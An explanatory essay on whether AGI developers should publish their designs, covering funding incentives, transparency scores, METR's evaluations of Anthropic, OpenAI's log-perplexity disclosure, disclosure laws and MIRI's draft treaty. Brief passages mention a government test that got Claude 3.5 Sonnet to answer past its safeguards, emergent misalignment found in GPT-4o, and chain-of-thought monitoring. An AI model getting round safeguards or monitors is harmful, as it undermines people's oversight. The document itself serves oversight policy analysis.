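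### What funders can see, and what they pay for

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that information is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge its value before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward. The thirty researchers with a cheaper way to train general AI would face this problem with investors. If they describe the method in full, an investor could take it to another company, but if they say only that it works, the investor has to trust them.

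Publishing a design lets funders judge it, because anyone can read the paper and experts can test its claims. This may be enough for a university or a charity that wants useful research. It doesn't suit an investor who wants a return, because other companies can read the paper too.

Suppose the researchers' method would earn $100 million a month for as long as nobody else has it, and nothing afterwards. As in the earlier example, rivals need six months to match the method if the researchers keep it secret and two months if they publish it. The method would therefore earn $600 million if kept secret and $200 million if published. If building the first system costs $300 million, a private investor would fund it only if the method stays secret. These numbers are invented, and a company with its own chips or customers would keep earning something after rivals caught up.

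Bostrom doesn't think there is a general answer to whether progress would slow down if a law or custom forced every developer in an industry to be open. Companies might spend less on research because they would profit less from it, but they would also waste less effort repeating one another's work. A single laboratory that chose openness for altruistic reasons would be more likely to speed progress up, because its rivals would keep their usual reasons to invest. Even then, in one economic model he cites, generous funders of open research drive away more private research than they pay for.

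OpenAI found that donations would not pay for what it wanted to build. In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that "powerful ideas are produced by top people", and that large computing clusters mattered less. Openness was a cheap way to attract such people. By early 2017, OpenAI writes, its founders had realised that AGI would need vast computing power, costing billions of dollars a year. In total, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The founders decided they needed a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI wrote this account while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to present the decision as unavoidable, but the donations could not have covered even one year of the expected spending.

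Developers can publish their work and still attract investors. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that release weights and technical reports, each raised more than half a billion dollars on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They sell access to their models and related services, so their business doesn't depend on keeping every method secret. A group whose only asset is one unpublished idea would find it harder to raise money after disclosing it.

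### OpenCog, MIRI and Safe Superintelligence

Goertzel's OpenCog shows what an open AGI project can raise. Its design and code were public, so volunteers and academics could judge them and contribute. Google paid students to work on the project through its Summer of Code programme in 2008 and 2009, and a Hong Kong government fund later supported work on it with a local university. The largest sum came in December 2017, when SingularityNET, a company Goertzel co-founded to build an open market for AI services, raised $36 million by selling digital tokens. SingularityNET later supported OpenCog's successor, Hyperon, which was still under development in 2025. Being open gained the project collaborators and enough money to continue, but far too little money to train a leading model.

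In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute identified 45 projects in 30 countries that were trying to build AGI, including OpenCog. Most published open-source code. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European research programme funded mainly with public money. Projects could therefore be both open and large in 2017. When Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020, they found 72 projects in 37 countries, which were generally smaller, less open-source and more concentrated in private companies. Both surveys relied on public information, so they would have missed any project that kept its existence secret and probably make the field look more open than it was.

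Publishing helped MIRI raise money before 2018, when it stopped publishing most of its research for fear of spreading dangerous ideas. In 2016, the foundation Open Philanthropy had its advisers review MIRI's papers. The advisers were not very impressed, and the foundation gave MIRI $500,000. The next year it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher with no ties to MIRI had praised a new MIRI paper on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

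After 2018, outsiders had much less of MIRI's work to review. A writer known as Larks published a comparison of AI safety organisations every December to help donors choose where to give. Larks had donated to MIRI for years and thought highly of its work, but decided in the 2018 review not to give that year because MIRI disclosed too little. MIRI's year-end fundraiser raised about $2.5 million in 2017, $950,000 in 2018 and $600,000 in 2019. Secrecy may have contributed to the fall, but cryptocurrency prices, which had made some of MIRI's donors rich in 2017, also collapsed in 2018.

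Large donors more than made up for the loss. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million in 2020, setting the amount by consulting a committee of people it trusted, without a new review of the research. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million. MIRI could still raise money, but it came increasingly from a few people who already trusted its leaders. By December 2025, MIRI was working mainly on policy and public communication. That month it held its first public fundraiser in six years and asked for $6 million. Ordinary donors could judge its new work more easily because it included a bestselling book.

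Safe Superintelligence raised far more money while disclosing far less. Sutskever founded it with two colleagues in June 2024, eight years after his email about openness and recruitment, and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It had ten employees when it raised $1 billion that September, and it raised another $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that job candidates had to leave their phones in a container that blocks radio signals, and that the company discouraged employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn. By November 2025 it had not released a product, but Sutskever said he now thought it was more important than before for the public to see powerful AI as it develops.

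His investors could not inspect a design, so they presumably relied on his record, which was largely public. He had co-written some of the best-known papers in deep learning while at the University of Toronto, Google and OpenAI. David Silver also had a public record, from leading DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, when he left to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round and is now worth $5.1 billion, according to Nolan. A secretive company can rely for some time on reputations its founders earned by publishing elsewhere. The thirty researchers could do this only if some of them were already famous.

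Investors may not care much about a new company's publication policy. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, promised in February 2025 to publish papers and code often. A few months later it raised $2 billion in its first round, as much as Safe Superintelligence had raised in April. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that investors were paying mainly for the people.

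### Do the staff and money make AGI safer?

A careful group that publishes can use the staff and money this attracts for safety work, or to stay ahead of careless rivals. But neither Stern nor Sauermann and Roach asked whether people who want to publish are more careful than people who don't. A careless developer can offer the same freedom to publish, and during the 2010s nearly every large AI laboratory did. These laboratories shared many methods without any of them gaining much advantage in hiring.

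Publication can also attract people and money to the field as a whole. Suppose a paper draws 100 new researchers into AI, and careful groups employ a fifth of the researchers already there. If the newcomers spread out in the same proportions, careful groups gain 20 people and everyone else gains 80. Careful groups' share of researchers grows only if they attract more than a fifth of the newcomers. They might if the paper is about safety, because it will mostly interest people who want to work on safety, whereas a paper that shows how to train general AI for a tenth of the cost will interest anyone who wants to build it.

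Researchers who become well known can also use their reputation to leave and start companies. Zeki's founder told Nolan that more of DeepMind's research-minded staff were doing this and "bringing some of their friends with them". Silver's company is one example, and another is Reflection AI, which two other former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024. Publishing at DeepMind helped make these researchers credible to investors, and some now compete with it. A laboratory that publishes to recruit may therefore eventually add to its rivals, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, more teams mean a higher average risk.

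Anthropic's policy of publishing safety research while withholding capability findings avoids some of these problems. It lets researchers publish some work under their own names and appeals most to those who care about safety. The policy doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's hiring, but the company was also growing quickly and could offer valuable stock, so the policy may have had little to do with its success. A small laboratory without those advantages might attract fewer people with safety papers alone. It would also have to decide which of its safety findings reveal how to make a model more capable, and staff who want to publish would have an incentive to say that very few do.

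## Can developers disclose enough for safety without giving away the design?

A developer can let outsiders check its work without publishing its training method. It can release test results, safety plans or a measure of its progress, and show the rest to people it trusts. Anthropic and OpenAI each tried something like this in November 2026, when most leading developers were keeping the details of their training secret.

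### What leading developers withhold

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a yearly survey led from Stanford University. The researchers check each company's public statements about one flagship model against 100 indicators, such as whether the company discloses how much energy it used in training. The score is the number of indicators the company satisfies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) explains that, for the previous edition, each developer prepared a report on its own model and could dispute its score. Through this process, developers disclosed new information on an average of 16 indicators each.

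AI companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. Companies have become more secretive, but the drop in the average exaggerates the change because the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators and the first to score Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) sorts 13 companies into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best, earning about five times as many points as the rest on "upstream" questions about how the developer built the model. The 13 companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power, which are part of an AGI design.

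The index treats every disclosure as good. IBM scored highest, but its models are well behind the frontier, so a rival would learn little from its training details. To get a perfect score, the thirty researchers with the cheaper training method would have to publish much of their design. The index is therefore more useful for finding out what companies keep secret than for judging whether they should.

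### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys and internal analyses. It also interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic refused a few requests and kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

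In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

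The result depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

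Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and say whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The full report was about 100 pages long, and METR said that readers of the public version had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

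The redactions matter most for the forecast. METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would seriously slow Anthropic over the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Other experts might have changed it again, but they can't check the analysis of those bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it.

Readers can still compare Anthropic's released models, but Mowshowitz points out that these alone could also mean that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration is much clearer once METR includes the unreleased models. So the public learned something from the report that it could not have worked out for itself, but had few ways to find a mistake in it.

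Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said Anthropic did not reveal what was driving the speed-up because the information was commercially sensitive and because sharing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

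### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

McCandlish's two reasons usually support the same redactions. If the thirty researchers' method would save a rival six months, there are good commercial and safety reasons to hide it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it more cause than usual to control what it disclosed. Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can look for cases where only one of the two reasons supports a redaction.

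One such case is information that might embarrass a company but would not help its rivals. In August, Anthropic said in its public Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but also thought the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from data in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

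"Not yet twice as fast" is consistent with 1.97, but it suggests a lower number. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Knowing the exact number would not help a competitor train a better model, so the roadmap argument gives little reason to leave it out. But the number mattered for safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

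A company's safety reason for hiding a method mostly disappears once every serious competitor has it, but the company may still want to hide how it spends its money. A company that mainly fears speeding up others could therefore promise to review each redaction after, say, a year. McCandlish's statement included no date for such a review.

The most direct check is to have someone who has read the missing text judge each redaction. METR has done this with mixed results. In 2025 METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented on what the company had removed. After METR evaluated GPT-5, its researcher Lucas Sato said that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. But a company can avoid visible redactions by writing less in the first place. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report,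 had no specific redactions to comment on, because Anthropic had based much of that report on evidence it never included.

Whether a particular redaction was right depends on how much time the information would have saved rivals and what outside experts could have done with it. The company's motive may not affect that judgment, but it is more useful for guessing what the company will hide next.

### OpenAI publishes a measure of progress

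On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released something companies normally keep to themselves: how well its models do at the end of pretraining, before any later training. The measure is log-perplexity. Before each token in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*ᵢ, then over *N* tokens

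log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0, so lower is better. If the score is *L*, then e^(−*L*) is the probability the model typically gave to the right token (a geometric mean). The last column below uses this formula, assuming OpenAI reports natural logarithms, as is usual. The test text is OpenAI's internal code.

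| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| Model that began solving open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

These small steps multiply over a long text. A model that scores 0.76 assigns the correct 20-token line of code about a hundred times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

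These numbers show OpenAI's progress but not its methods, so nobody could build a model from them. Pachocki admits, though, that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Competitors may also learn which research is worth pursuing. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then steep improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. A rival that had concluded pretraining could yield little more now has a reason to invest in it again, much as GPT-3 encouraged Google and DeepMind to build larger models. Pachocki decided that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the downside of publishing the numbers.

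He wants developers to agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other indicators, and on what they must achieve before they pass it. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then set another limit. Such an agreement needs a number that every company can report without explaining how it trains its models, so log-perplexity is an attractive candidate.

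Microsoft soon followed with the figure in the table. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said this made the company's base model roughly comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two companies could compare scores directly because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test text and used the same tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Other companies use different tokenisers, which can make scores per token misleading. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and scores 0.95. The first has the lower, and so better, score per token, but its total over the file is 200, against 190 for the second, so the second model predicts the file better. Suleyman suggested dividing the total by the number of bytes instead, which solves this problem. Companies would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on.

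A more serious objection is that the measure covers only pretraining. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 despite a similar score, mostly because of the shift to reasoning models. If companies agreed not to go below 0.70, they could stop there and put more effort into later training. OpenAI acknowledges this gap, and also that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach and that apparent progress will slow near that floor even if the models keep improving quickly.

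Other critics doubted what the graph shows. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worried that its shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. That makes it hard to set a safe limit, which has to be below the score at which a dangerous capability appears.

A binding limit would also give companies a reason to report high scores. A company showing off its progress wants a low score, but if it needed permission to continue, it could raise the score by testing on unusual text or reporting the result from an early version of the model. An evaluator with access to the model would therefore have to run the test.

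Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, uses OpenAI's release to question Anthropic's redactions. He suspects that METR's unredacted report contains similar numbers for Anthropic's models, though he has no inside information, and argues that such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them. But the same disclosure can harm one company more than another. A company may also have a legal reason for silence. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public, was in a legally restricted "quiet period" until 14 December and risked being sued over any important figure missing from its share prospectus.

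### Other ways to share part of a design

Partial disclosure can also depend on who receives the information.

| Arrangement | Who learns something | What they learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Customers or chosen researchers | How a system behaves, sometimes how it works inside | They may not learn how the developer trained it |
| Delayed publication | Everyone, later | The method | Rivals may find it first, or may still be behind |
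| Review before publication | Reviewers, then everyone | The method, minus anything removed | Someone has to decide who may see the rest |
| Embedded evaluators | A small outside team | Nearly everything relevant to risk | The public has to trust the team |
| Reports to regulators | Officials | Whatever the law specifies | Officials may lack expertise or leak the information |

Structured access lets outsiders use or study a system under certain conditions, without receiving the system or its design. The researcher Toby Shevlane proposed the term in 2022 for arrangements between total secrecy and handing over a model. In the simplest form, people send questions and read the answers, which can be enough to find a problem. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes a 2024 test in which US and British government institutes got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give answers that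 its safeguards should have prevented.

Auditors who can only question a model can miss hidden faults. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors also need to inspect a model's internal calculations, train it further and read documents about its development. A company can allow some of this on its own computers without handing over the weights. Outsiders discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o through this kind of access.

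Structured access is harder to arrange for an idea than for an existing system. The thirty researchers have a training method and some small models, but no full-scale system for outsiders to test. They could let outside researchers test the small models or request new ones trained in particular ways. This would expose some of the method's faults while keeping the method secret, but it would miss any fault that appears only at full scale.

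Delaying publication is simpler. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages while it watched for misuse, and published the largest version in November 2019, three months after the two Brown students had rebuilt it. So a fixed delay can be too long, or too short if nobody else is close to the same result when it ends. A better rule might be to publish once a capable rival has independently found the same thing, although the thirty researchers might not hear about it.

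Researchers who wait to publish also risk losing the credit, but they can avoid this with a cryptographic commitment. They run the finished paper through a public function that turns any document into a short code, and they post only the code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the paper, but if the researchers publish the paper later, anyone can run the same function and confirm that the paper existed when the code was posted. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676 when he published his law of springs as an anagram and gave the solution two years later. A commitment proves who had an idea first, though it doesn't prove that the idea works.

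Pre-publication review has a more troubled history. In 2011, after two teams had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods and give them only to scientists who needed them. The compromise failed largely because officials had no workable system ready for choosing those scientists and sending them the details. After an expert meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication and the teams revised their papers, the board reversed its position in March 2012, and both papers appeared within a few months. AI has no equivalent board, and most people who review a leading company's work before publication are its employees.

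### Evaluators with a desk in the building

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. This arrangement is separate from the November METR report and has different terms. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

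These terms are much better for outsiders than the right to redact anything non-public. They still protect much of the design, though how much will depend largely on what counts as architecture. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share some safety information publicly because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and it gives computing power and training as examples of the latter. METR used both to explain why Anthropic was speeding up.

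Few other evaluators have this much freedom. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (backlist) describes an earlier project in which METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no control over its conclusions.

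Some security professionals doubted that six people were enough. In *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, one of them, Jacob Krell, told Global Security Mag that such a small team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with documents and would inevitably leave some unread. A larger team would find more, but each additional member could leak the design or take what they know to a competitor, and an evaluator that works inside several companies will eventually know secrets from all of them.

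METR's Ajeya Cotra raised a different objection in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written before either arrangement became public. Cotra argues that companies aren't yet making safety claims precise enough to verify, so outsiders need to see much more of the evidence itself. Published evidence lets scientists form their own views and expose an evaluator that is incompetent or too friendly to the company. It also lets competing companies copy each other's safety practices, since they find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private.

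This is a strong argument against relying on evaluators alone. If METR learns that one company has a better way to monitor its models but METR can't describe it, no other company becomes safer. But a competitor can copy a safety practice only if the description is detailed, and some of those details will also show how the company trains its models. Cotra accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property. Her proposal works best for evidence such as incident records, failed safety tests and monitoring procedures, which reveal much more about risk than about how to make a model more capable.

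### What the law requires

No major AI law requires a company to publish a design. The European Union, California and New York differ in which information goes to officials and which goes to the public.

| Law | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used in training | On request, the architecture, training methods, main design choices and computing power; reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful models |
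| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework much like California's | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

The EU's AI Act goes furthest, because it lets the EU's AI Office demand technical documents that contain a large part of a design, though officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The Act also requires companies to give customers who build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It applies stricter rules to models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. These duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, so they might not cover a system that a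 company uses only for its own research.

California's SB 53 covers more of this gap by requiring large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This addresses part of Kokotajlo's worry about companies building AGI in secret, although the office gets only the company's summary, not the evidence behind it.

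SB 53 also lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the stated reason was true. METR's table of missing evidence served a similar purpose, but Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily.

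The American laws might not cover the thirty researchers. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law also focuses on large companies. If the new method cuts the computing power needed for a dangerous system from 5 × 10²⁶ operations to 5 × 10²⁵, the system falls below California's threshold. Laws based on computing power are therefore weakest against the kind of discovery that makes publication dangerous. The EU's lower threshold would still cover the model, but only if the researchers brought it to Europe.

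### Limiting the research itself

MIRI would go much further and stop most of this research. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and track any cluster with more than about 16 leading AI chips. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. The thirty researchers could not legally continue their work or decide for themselves whether to publish it.

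MIRI's proposed treaty restricts research as well as computing power because limits on computing power become less effective as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, a thousand times the limit. If better methods cut that number by a factor of 3 each year, the system could be trained within the limit after about six years. If they cut it by a factor of 16 each year, as MIRI's team estimated for recent models, that would take two and a half years. A treaty that allowed research would have to keep lowering its limit until it covered ordinary computers.

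The biggest objection is that the treaty would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can find a data centre, but eight chips would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett examined, and the treaty doesn't track numbers that small. Governments would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spying, which means watching what scientists work on and perhaps what they say to each other. A supporter could answer that the treaty doesn't need to catch every idea, because using one at full scale still takes a data centre. That answer is convincing only while full-scale use requires computing power well above the treaty's limit.

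The treaty would also have to specify which research it bans. A vague rule could deter useful work, including safety research such as interpretability, which has occasionally helped make models more capable. But if the treaty listed the forbidden topics precisely, anyone willing to cheat would know where to look, as Bostrom's warning about drawing attention to dangerous ideas suggests.

In the United States, a ban on publishing research on AGI designs would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to block an article in *The Progressive* magazine about how hydrogen bombs work, which the writer had compiled largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information. Even with a specific law on nuclear secrets and a weapon whose danger nobody disputed, it delayed the article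 by only about six months.

Hibbard would instead object that the officials who judged which work was dangerous would know more about the most powerful methods than anyone they governed. A government that broke the treaty could use a list of the best ideas while most of its competitors were legally barred from pursuing them. MIRI's answer is mutual verification, in which each side can inspect the other's chips. This is more reassuring about large data centres than about a secret laboratory working on methods, which might need very few chips until it was ready to build.
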